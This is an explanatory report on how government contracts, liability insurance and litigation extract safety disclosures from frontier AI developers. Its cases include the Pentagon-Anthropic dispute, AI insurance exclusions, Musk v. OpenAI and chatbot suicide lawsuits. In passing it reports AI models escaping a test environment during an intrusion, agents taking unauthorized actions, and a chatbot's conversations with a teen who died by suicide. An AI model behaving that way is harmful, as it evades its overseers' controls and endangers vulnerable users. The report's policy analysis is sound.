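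MORSECORP's case shows the value of asking vendors for a score, because a vague promise to follow good security practices would have been harder to disprove. The company corrected its score in June 2023, almost a year after the consultant's finding and three months after it received a subpoena. Most statements about the safety of frontier models are closer to a vague promise than to a score, since neither OMB nor GSA has set a standard score for vendors to report.

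These cases can be slow. Aerojet's former head of cybersecurity sued in 2015, and the company settled nearly seven years later. A whistleblower must file in secret so that the Justice Department can investigate, and the case often stays secret for years. The department can also have a case dismissed over the whistleblower's objection, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023.

The government kept bringing False Claims Act cases over cybersecurity after Trump took office, even as it withdrew the attestation requirement. No case under the Act appears to have accused a frontier developer of lying about its safety tests. A whistleblower in such a case would not have to be on the developer's safety team, just as with complaints to the SEC.

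### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power to try to remove Anthropic's restrictions on the use of its model, Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.

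Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the appeals court's opinion for what happened next:

- **February 24:** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new term.
- **February 26:** Anthropic refused.
- **March 3:** Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk.
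- **March 6:** The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The label also restricted defense contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work. Many of Anthropic's other customers also sell to the military, so the label was much more serious than losing a customer.

The department argued that it should decide how to use its tools within the law, and that a supplier with its own limits might disable or alter a model the military was relying on during an operation. An army has good reason to worry about software that its maker might withdraw in a crisis. Anthropic argued that the security-risk label was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers. The company had stated its limits openly during negotiations, and the department could have bought from another supplier without applying the label.

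The department had relied on two legal designations, which Anthropic challenged in different courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one of them was "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by that law. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. The rulings rest on different laws, so the company's win in San Francisco did not remove the restrictions the appeals court upheld.

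Civilian agencies can still buy Claude. On October 27, GSA expanded its deal with Anthropic, giving agencies 40% off usage with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

The dispute could make vendors less candid with government buyers. OMB's guidance tells agencies to collect each vendor's acceptable use policy, and the restrictions in Anthropic's policy led to its exclusion. A company that wants military contracts now has a reason to write fewer restrictions or describe them less clearly. GSA's first draft clause would have barred AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places that draft just after the government's break with Anthropic. In June, GSA dropped the draft's broad license for "any lawful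 Government purpose."

### Who can avoid the questions

Purchasing conditions bind only companies that want to sell to the government, and a buyer that bans a developer gives up its power to ask that developer for information. OMB's December guidance also exempts models that agencies obtain under free, open-source licenses, though agencies are supposed to examine these before using them. Agencies generally ask about products they might buy, so they may not ask about a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

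Agencies often buy models through resellers or cloud companies, so the developer may have no contract with the government. OMB acknowledges that the information agencies get then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. GSA's final clause extends duties only to subcontractors that handle government data, so a developer that licenses its model to a cloud company and never handles the data might not be covered.

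The price of a contract also affects how well the threat of damages deters false statements. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered their models to federal agencies for $1 per agency. Damages of three times $1 would not deter either company, so a fraud case over such a sale would have to rely on the fixed penalties or on other losses to the agency. Larger contracts make a false statement more expensive, but they may also make an agency reluctant to cut off a model that its staff use every day.

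Outsiders can request a vendor's answers under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold confidential business information, so a journalist might get a contract and the name of a test but not the score. Agencies could write a publication requirement into the contract, but neither OMB's memos nor GSA's clause requires them to.

The terms are also easy to change. OMB's April 2025 memo replaced one that the Biden administration had issued only months earlier. GSA adopted its clause as a deviation from its regulations, which let it act before completing a formal rulemaking. It plans to hold that rulemaking, with another round of public comments, but has set no date. Until then, it can rescind the clause with a new memo.

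## What insurers ask, and what they learn

An insurer, like a government buyer, can refuse to deal with a developer that won't answer its questions. It has a stronger reason to ask, because it must pay if the model causes a loss that the policy covers. A change of president doesn't remove that reason. But insurers ask to protect their own money, and what a developer tells them normally stays between the two companies.

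### From the application to the claim

A developer seeking liability insurance first fills in an application. The underwriter, who decides whether to offer cover and at what price, can ask for test results and for details of past incidents and each model's safeguards. The insurer Beazley already asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

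If an applicant gives a false answer that affects the insurer's decision, the insurer can usually rescind the policy, treating it as though it had never existed. Most states expect applicants to volunteer little beyond what the insurer asks, but California's insurance code requires them to share material facts that they know and the insurer has no way to find out. The insurer can rescind even if the omission was an honest mistake. A developer insured under California law may therefore have to tell its insurer about an alarming test result that it could leave out of a quarterly report without giving investors grounds to sue.

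Insurers use this power. In 2022 Travelers sued to rescind the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated in its application that it used multifactor authentication, but Travelers found that it did so only for its firewall. The two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy.

Once a policy is in force, the insurer can inspect the company, make cover conditional on particular safeguards and change the price at renewal. After a loss, the company has to cooperate with the insurer's investigation. Many liability policies also let a company report an incident that might lead to a claim, so that a later lawsuit falls under the policy in force at the time of the report. That gives a developer a reason to tell its insurer about a near miss before anyone sues.

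The public rarely learns what a company told its insurer or why its premium went up. Insurers do file their standard policy wording with state regulators, and a dispute like the one over the Travelers policy can put an application into the court record.

### When an insurer pays for information

Suppose two developers each apply for $1 billion of cover against a disaster that would cost exactly that much. One has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing it in a given year and the other a 1-in-100 chance. Each developer knows its own risk, but the insurer can't tell which is riskier.

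| | Safer developer | Riskier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster in a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected yearly payout with $1 billion of cover | $1 million | $10 million |
| Expected yearly payout with $50 million of cover | $50,000 | $500,000 |

If the insurer charges both developers the average, $5.5 million, the safer one would pay more than five times its expected loss and would probably decline. The insurer would then cover only the riskier developer and lose an average of $4.5 million a year. Economists call this adverse selection.

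The insurer would learn little about which developer is safer by waiting to see whether either has a disaster. Over ten years, the safer developer has a 99% chance of avoiding one and the riskier developer has a 90% chance, so both will probably have clean records. To tell them apart, the insurer needs test results, reports of near misses or an inspection.

Suppose a $1 million audit could reliably identify the safer developer, which would pay up to $4 million a year for cover. The audit would be worth buying, because the insurer could charge that developer $3 million, enough to pay for the audit and the $1 million expected loss and leave $1 million for overhead and profit. If the audit cost $5 million, the insurer would have to charge at least $6 million, and the safer developer would go without cover. Without the audit, the insurer could charge every developer more than $10 million or exclude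 the risk.

An insurer that can't afford to lose $1 billion won't sell the full cover, however good its information, and may exclude the risk altogether. If it limits the policy to $50 million instead, telling the two developers apart is worth only $450,000 a year to it, so it won't pay $1 million to do so, though it might send a questionnaire.

### Exclusions in standard policies

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by preparing to exclude it from coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced forms that exclude harm caused by generative AI. The forms' definition covers any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code (Big "I", *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*), so it includes every frontier language model.

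More than 60 insurers filed to use AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI in a complaint. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents. OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face intrusion 11 days later.

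Insurers with permission to exclude AI from coverage don't necessarily do so. AIG, for example, said it had no plans to use the option it had obtained. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that the extent of the exclusions might not be clear until businesses renewed their policies. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, think fears that AI will become uninsurable are exaggerated, because insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies.

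The new exclusions may change less for catastrophic risks than they seem to. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers it all but certain that existing policies exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. An insurer that excludes a danger has no financial reason to ask about it, so exclusions reduce what insurers learn.

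### How the largest developers insure themselves

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, a broker, although Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the figure was disputed. Large companies can buy billions of dollars of cover for more familiar risks, such as property damage. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said insurers lacked enough capacity to cover model providers. Insurers rely on most of their customers not having a disaster in the same year, and his main worry was that one mistake in a widely used model could cause thousands of losses at once.

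OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money and creating a captive, an insurance company that it would own, according to Carrier Management (2025). Anthropic was partly using its own funds to cover potential settlements. Self-insurance can make financial sense, but it means that no outside insurer questions the company. A captive that passes some of its risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, would still have to answer the reinsurer's questions.

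Anthropic warned in its S-1 that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports. The public has learned more about the limits of Anthropic's cover from this filing than from any insurer.

*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing also disclosed the rising cost of insuring the company's directors and officers. For a listed developer, this type of policy may be the most promising source of questions from insurers. It pays when shareholders accuse executives of misleading them, so the insurer has a reason to compare what the company tells investors with what its safety team knows. Some insurers are seeking to exclude AI from these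 policies too.

### Insurance that comes with an audit

A few insurers, by contrast, sell coverage for AI failures. Munich Re agrees with the customer on an error rate for an AI system and pays if the system exceeds that rate. Armilla AI covers failures such as false output, up to $25 million per customer.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with its own safety standard, AIUC-1. The startup launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). It offers certified companies up to $50 million of cover, and outside evaluators check these companies every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

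AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and privacy, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. They address problems such as an agent taking unauthorized actions. Anyone can read the standard, and a customer can ask a vendor for its certificate. The certificate shows that the company passed, but it may not give the scores or the weaknesses the evaluators found.

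The standard covers AI agents that businesses sell or use, so a developer could get a product certified without having its unreleased models examined. The $50 million limit also gives AIUC little financial reason to investigate the risk of a billion-dollar disaster.

Insurers have trouble judging frontier models. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that Anthropic's restrictions on access to its Mythos model and the saturation of public benchmarks left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk." Anthropic restricted access for safety reasons, but this also kept out people who might have priced the model's risks.

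### Does any law require insurance?

No US federal law requires a frontier developer to insure against harm its models cause. The California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and the EU's AI Act don't require it either, and none of the leading bills appears to. The FRONTIER Act relies on assessment reports instead, and the earlier Great American Artificial Intelligence Act draft relied on audits.

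Calls for compulsory insurance come mainly from researchers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to adopt a mandate modeled on the one for nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory cover for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Including near misses matters for disclosure because it would give insurers a reason to study failures that luckily hurt nobody.

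Other proposals would change how much liability a developer has to insure. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would make developers liable for catastrophic harm without the victim having to prove a defect, which would give developers more reason to buy cover. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), introduced in February, would instead limit liability for developers that meet certain safety and transparency requirements. If such a law made lawsuits less likely to succeed, insurers would have less reason to examine the developer.

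### Nuclear power's confidential ratings

Nuclear power is the best precedent for insurance that produces detailed safety information. Since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress has required operators of large reactors to carry the maximum liability cover available from private insurers, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, which brings the total cover to roughly $16 billion. Each company therefore has a financial stake in how safely the others run their reactors.

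After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's teams, which include experts from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 to 5. Plant owners also belong to a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their own plants and the cost of long shutdowns. The insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad rating can raise what an owner pays.

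INPO gives its findings to the plant's management and lets federal regulators see them, but it doesn't publish them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold INPO reports from a public-interest group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not customarily release such material. This confidentiality may make plant staff franker with inspectors, but it also prevents residents near a plant from looking up its rating.

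Residents do have another source, because the commission inspects plants itself and publishes its findings. American reactors became more reliable after 1979, but federal oversight also tightened, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO or the insurers. Both inspection systems can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through most of the steel in part of the reactor vessel's lid. Neither INPO nor the commission had caught the damage in the years it took to develop.

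A July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere outlines an AI version of Price-Anderson. Private insurance would pay about the first $500 million, and an industry fund would add tens of billions of dollars, at the low end of that range. CSIS points out that a reactor accident happens at one known site under one regulator, while a flaw in a model could hurt thousands of businesses at once. Deciding which losses the flaw had caused would also be harder.

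The inspections would be harder to copy than the payments. Electric utilities with plants in different regions can share their mistakes without losing many customers to each other, but frontier developers compete directly. An inspector on loan from OpenAI would learn a lot that Anthropic wants to keep secret, so a developers' mutual would probably need inspectors who worked for none of its members.

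### Cyber insurance and the lawyers

Cyber insurance covers risks much closer to those of AI, and its record is less encouraging. The first policies appeared in the late 1990s, and the market took about 20 years to mature. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that cyber insurance improved security much. Insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks.

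Insurers could learn a lot from claims, since a technical investigation after a breach can show how the attacker got in and which safeguard failed. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on interviews with more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others in the field, found that lawyers often keep those facts from insurers. Companies commonly put a lawyer in charge of the investigation so that they can claim legal privilege, which would stop opponents in a lawsuit from obtaining the results. To avoid losing that protection, the lawyers often refuse to give insurers written findings. They may also tell investigators not to recommend security improvements, because recommendations could look like an admission that the old defenses were inadequate.

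The lawyers have good reason to worry about sharing an investigator's report with an insurer. Attorneys writing on JD Supra advise that doing so can waive privilege, and courts have increasingly ordered companies to hand over reports that seem to serve a business purpose. But this caution leaves insurers without enough detailed reports to compare, so they can't find out which safeguards work.

*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) found that cyber insurers themselves often appointed the lawyers who directed breach investigations. The insurers did this to limit the cost of lawsuits over the current breach, even though it left them knowing less about how to prevent the next one.

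The same thing could happen after an AI incident. Test logs and a model's reasoning would help an insurer understand why the model had escaped its test environment, but they would also help the victim's lawyers. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a complete log of the models' actions. CSIS reported in September that OpenAI had not agreed. An insurer that relied on Hugging Face for information would not have the complete log either.

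A legislature could let companies share technical findings with insurers without waiving privilege, though victims might then argue that insurers knew more than they did. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardized data on AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to collect it. The data would help insurers set prices and, if published, could inform the public.

### Can insurers act as regulators?

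Insurance normally creates moral hazard, meaning a company may take less care because someone else will pay for its mistakes. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, 2012) argues, optimistically, that insurers can more than offset this because they know about many companies' accidents and make money by preventing losses. Like a regulator, an insurer works out which precautions are worthwhile and checks whether companies take them.

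Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers do this much less often than the theory suggests. An insurer that pays for safety research can't easily stop competitors from using the results, and one that imposes strict conditions may lose customers to a more lenient rival. Insurers can also reduce payouts without making anyone safer, by helping customers avoid liability through box-checking or hiding information.

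If Ben-Shahar and Logue are right about frontier AI, an insurer with enough money at stake would demand the test results that state laws let companies summarize, and could change its requirements at every renewal. But Abraham and Schwarcz's argument implies that insurers will care about catastrophic risk only up to the limit of the policy. They would pay nothing after human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, so insurers would pay at most 0.2% of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster.

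Trout nevertheless thinks insurance could reduce catastrophic AI risk under the right law. He proposes requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes only, through one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual. A single insurer wouldn't have to compete by asking fewer questions, and it would get the full benefit of its own research. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a captive insurer. He works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research.

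The skeptics describe the present market better. Low limits and exclusions give insurers little reason to investigate catastrophic risks. Trout's proposal might change that, but it depends on legislation, so insurance can't easily make up for a government's refusal to regulate. The largest developers also have less need to buy cover voluntarily as they grow. In 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, Trout thought a $20 billion liability might bankrupt it unless it could raise more money. By June 2026 Anthropic was worth about $965 billion, so it could probably survive a liability of that size now.

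A legislature that required insurance would also have to decide who could see the insurer's findings. It could require the insurer to publish a safety rating for each developer, which INPO has never had to do for nuclear plants. Developers would probably be less candid if the ratings were public, but customers and neighboring businesses would learn which developer the insurer considered most dangerous.

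## What lawsuits force into the open

A developer can avoid an insurer's questions by going without insurance, but it can't opt out of being sued. If a case reaches discovery, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand emails, test logs and draft reports, and question employees under oath. SB 53 doesn't give California officials that power. How much the public learns depends on how far the case gets and what the judge lets the parties keep secret.

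### From the complaint to the settlement

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes what the defendant allegedly did. The public can usually read it, but lawyers often write it before seeing any of the company's files, so it contains accusations rather than proof.

The defendant normally responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff would have no case even if the alleged facts were true. Since two Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009, plaintiffs in federal court have had to allege enough facts to make their claim plausible. That can be difficult for someone who suspects a company of hiding a failed test, because the company holds the proof. Zambrano's *Discovery as Regulation* points out that courts have used the cost of discovery to justify such barriers.

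In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and that the judge did not allow another attempt.

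If a case survives, each side can request relevant documents, as long as producing them isn't too burdensome for what is at stake. The other side normally has 30 days to respond. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath in depositions. By default, each side can take up to ten depositions of up to seven hours each. A witness who lies commits perjury, and a judge can punish a company that destroys evidence. Companies may withhold confidential communications with their lawyers, which is one reason they put lawyers in charge of investigating their failures.

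The two sides usually agree on a protective order before they exchange anything sensitive. The order often lets a company mark its own documents confidential, and the judge reviews them only if someone objects.

Some of this evidence may reach the court file when a lawyer attaches it to a motion, such as a request for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the case without a trial. Levine and Girion (2019) told Congress in *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, Reuters News* that unless a case goes to trial, discovery material generally becomes public only through such filings. But either side can ask the judge to seal the filings.

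| Stage | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|
| Complaint | The accusations |
| Motion to dismiss | The legal arguments and the ruling |
| Document requests and depositions | Nothing, unless a dispute reaches the judge |
| Summary judgment | The evidence that lawyers attach, unless the judge seals it |
| Trial | The testimony and most of the exhibits |
| Settlement | Often only that the case has ended |

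Suppose the town that sues Alder, the hypothetical developer, receives 400,000 pages in discovery. Its lawyers attach 300 of them to their argument for a trial, including the log of a test in which novices got into a water utility's controls in 12 of 40 attempts. Alder asks the judge to seal 200 of those pages, including the log. The judge agrees, and the case settles a month later. The public can read 100 of the 400,000 pages.

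Settlement terms can stay secret even from other defendants in the same case. Musk's companies sued Apple and OpenAI together, and in September 2026 a judge refused to show OpenAI the terms of Apple's settlement, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026).

### How evidence left the public file

American courts used to be more open. Under the federal rules of 1938, lawyers had to file depositions and other important discovery material in court, where anyone could read it. Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019) describes how this openness helped Ron Motley, a lawyer for sick asbestos workers. In 1978 he found a list of evidence from another worker's case in a New Jersey court file. The list led him to the papers of Sumner Simpson, a former president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan.

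In 1935 Simpson had written to another company's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Motley had been losing cases because juries believed the companies had only recently learned of the danger. No protective order covered the papers, so he gave them to other lawyers and a reporter. Congress held hearings within months, and workers began to win. The trust funds that asbestos companies later set up have paid more than $30 billion.

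Two changes made it much harder to repeat what Motley did. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* that pretrial depositions "are not public components of a civil trial," which made protective orders easier to defend. In 2000 a new federal rule barred lawyers from filing most discovery material until they used it in the case. Business lobbyists wanted the rule, and so did court clerks who had run out of room to store the paper.

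Judges are supposed to be stricter about sealing documents once a lawyer has filed them. Court filings are public by default, so a judge who seals one has to weigh the reasons for secrecy against the public's interest and explain the decision.

### Tobacco, PFOA and ignition switches

The tobacco industry's documents are the largest disclosure from American litigation. Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross sued the main cigarette companies in 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. Over the next four years, their lawyers obtained more than 30 million pages, some from the 1950s. The judge also ordered the release of about 39,000 documents that the companies had tried to withhold as privileged.

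The files confirmed that the companies had known much more about cancer and addiction than they admitted. For example, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer wrote in 1963 that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." That memo became public through a leak in 1994, around the time seven tobacco executives told Congress they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The tobacco companies settled with Minnesota in May 1998, near the end of the trial, for about $6 billion. Minnesota made them keep their document collections open to the public, and a settlement with 46 other states that November required them to put the documents online. The University of California, San Francisco, now runs an archive of more than 14 million documents. In 2006 a federal judge used the companies' files in ruling that they had defrauded the public for decades. In 2009 Congress let the Food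 and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco.

DuPont's records on PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, came out through a lawsuit over dead cows. Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia farmer, sued the company in 1999 over a landfill next to his land. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, came across a reference to PFOA and asked for everything DuPont had on it. DuPont refused until a judge ordered it to hand over the records, which ran to about 110,000 pages.

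Bilott learned that DuPont had known since 1984 that PFOA was in local tap water. In 1991 its scientists had set an internal limit for PFOA in drinking water, and the company found that a nearby supply exceeded it. In 2001 Bilott sent federal regulators a 972-page letter based on the documents. DuPont asked a court to stop him from giving the government such information, and the court refused.

A federal law already required companies to report evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused DuPont of breaking it, and in 2005 the company agreed to pay $16.5 million. A separate settlement with local residents paid for health research on about 69,000 people, which linked PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017, DuPont and its spin-off Chemours settled about 3,500 injury claims for $671 million. The EPA did not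 set a national limit on PFOA in drinking water until 2024.

Some General Motors (GM) cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. GM engineers noticed the problem in one model by 2001 and again in 2004, as the Chevrolet Cobalt went on sale. In 2010 Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in Georgia, and her parents sued. Their expert took switches apart and found that GM had improved the switch in later cars without changing its part number. In April 2013 their lawyer questioned the engineer responsible for the switch about the change under oath.

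GM settled with the Meltons five months later for $5 million, on confidential terms. It began recalling cars in February 2014, about ten years after the Cobalt's launch, and eventually recalled 2.6 million. A compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths, and GM paid $900 million in 2015 to settle a criminal case.

In all three cases, lawsuits revealed facts that the companies had kept from regulators or the public for at least a decade. But these cases are famous because the information came out, so we can't infer from them how often litigation exposes a danger.

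### What Reuters found about sealed evidence

In 2019, Reuters tried to measure how often courts keep information from lawsuits secret. Its reporters used software to search the records of 3.2 million federal civil suits filed between 2006 and 2016, and found that judges had allowed sealed filings in at least 65% of product liability cases. A sealed filing might contain only medical records or a trade secret, so the reporters then read the court records of 115 of the largest groups of product cases from the previous 20 years. Those cases covered nearly 250,000 claims of death or injury.

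According to Levine and Girion, judges had kept secret some evidence of a possible danger to the public in roughly half of these groups of cases, and in 85% of those they gave no explanation. The reporters had to work out what was in the sealed documents from other filings and unredacted passages, so they may have missed some.

Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) follows Purdue Pharma documents from a lawsuit West Virginia filed in 2001 over the company's marketing of the painkiller OxyContin. The documents showed that the drug often wore off before the 12 hours Purdue advertised and that its sales staff advised doctors to respond with larger doses. A judge relied on them in 2004 when he let the case go to trial, but he sealed them. Purdue then settled for $10 million.

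The evidence became public 12 years later, when the Los Angeles Times published a report based on leaked copies. In the meantime, a lawyer in Mississippi had asked permission to show 21 of Purdue's documents to the FDA, and a federal judge had refused.

Reuters counted 245,000 opioid deaths in those 12 years, but many of these people would have died even without the secrecy, and some took other drugs. Reuters' figures are good evidence that judges often seal safety information without the explanation the law requires, but weaker evidence of how much harm results.

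Defense lawyers have a case for secrecy. Al Cortese, a lobbyist who spent years defending it, told Reuters that company files are private property even in a lawsuit and that regulators can demand what they need to protect the public. Accusations can damage a company that did nothing wrong. Confidentiality can also help plaintiffs. A former West Virginia official told Reuters that the state had obtained Purdue's documents without risking a long dispute by accepting secrecy. If judges banned protective orders, companies would probably contest far more document requests.

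A narrower solution is to let lawyers share safety evidence with regulators without making it public. The federal highway safety agency recommended this to judges in 2016. The next year it opened an investigation of Goodyear tires, partly because of records an Arizona judge had released. A judge in an AI case could let lawyers send test results to the state officials who enforce frontier AI laws.

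### Musk v. OpenAI

The AI case that has gone furthest is a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024, claiming that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Musk helped found and fund OpenAI, and he owns a competing developer, xAI. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, safety came up mainly because it was part of the mission he accused the company of betraying. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's honesty. The trial produced a mixture of sworn testimony, lawyers' claims and gossip.

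| What the jury heard | Source | Bearing on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Altman wrongly said that company lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board | Sworn testimony of Mira Murati, former technology chief | Direct |
| OpenAI dissolved two teams working on long-term safety | Sworn testimony of Rosie Campbell, former employee | Direct, but public since 2024 |
| The board was extremely concerned that it had not been told about ChatGPT's release | Sworn testimony of Shivon Zilis, former director | Mostly about oversight |
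| Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | Claim by Musk's lawyer in a question to an expert witness | Direct, but not evidence by itself |
| "Sam this is very bad," Murati texted Altman after the board fired him | Text message | None |

Murati's testimony is the most useful item. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth about the legal clearance, she answered "no." A 2025 biography of Altman had already told much the same story, but a named executive has now confirmed it under oath, which is harder for OpenAI to dismiss than an anonymous account in a book.

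Murati's and Zilis's testimony also shows how much of the trial was about management. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes Murati saying that Altman told people contradictory things, yet she had wanted him to stay. The GPT-4 Turbo claim came up during testimony by David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, but Piedmont Exedra reports that he was giving an opinion on facts Musk's lawyer still had to prove. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that jurors also heard about Brockman's private journal.

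None of the widely reported testimony included a test result or described a dangerous ability that OpenAI had hidden. Musk didn't need such evidence to show that OpenAI had betrayed a charity, so his lawyers had little reason to look for it.

On May 18 the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to DW. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, but the testimony is public. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jury considered only the deadline, not the accusations, and that Musk said he would appeal.

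In April 2025, twelve former employees also asked the judge in the case to accept a brief that would put their views in the court record, Fortune (2025) reported. One of them, Todor Markov, said he had more to lose than to gain from taking part.

### Chatbots and suicide

Families have sued AI companies over harms that affect too few people per incident for the state frontier laws to cover. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, and Google, which had ties to the company. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot.

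In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. The ruling exposed both companies to discovery and a possible trial. That November, Character Technologies stopped minors from having open-ended chats with its characters. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury has seen any internal warnings about the app that Garcia's lawyers may have found.

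Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their complaint combines two very different kinds of information:

- **His conversations with ChatGPT.** The Raines found these on his phone. They are real documents, but the family had them before it sued.
- **OpenAI's conduct.** The family alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the chats, and that it squeezed safety tests of the GPT-4o model into a week to beat Google to a launch. The Washington Post had reported the rushed testing a year earlier.

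OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use. Discovery could show who saw the warnings and what they decided, but little such evidence has become public.

Two months after the suit, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It presented the figure along with improvements to ChatGPT. No court had ordered OpenAI to publish the figure, but the lawsuit and its publicity had given the company a reason to say how common the problem was.

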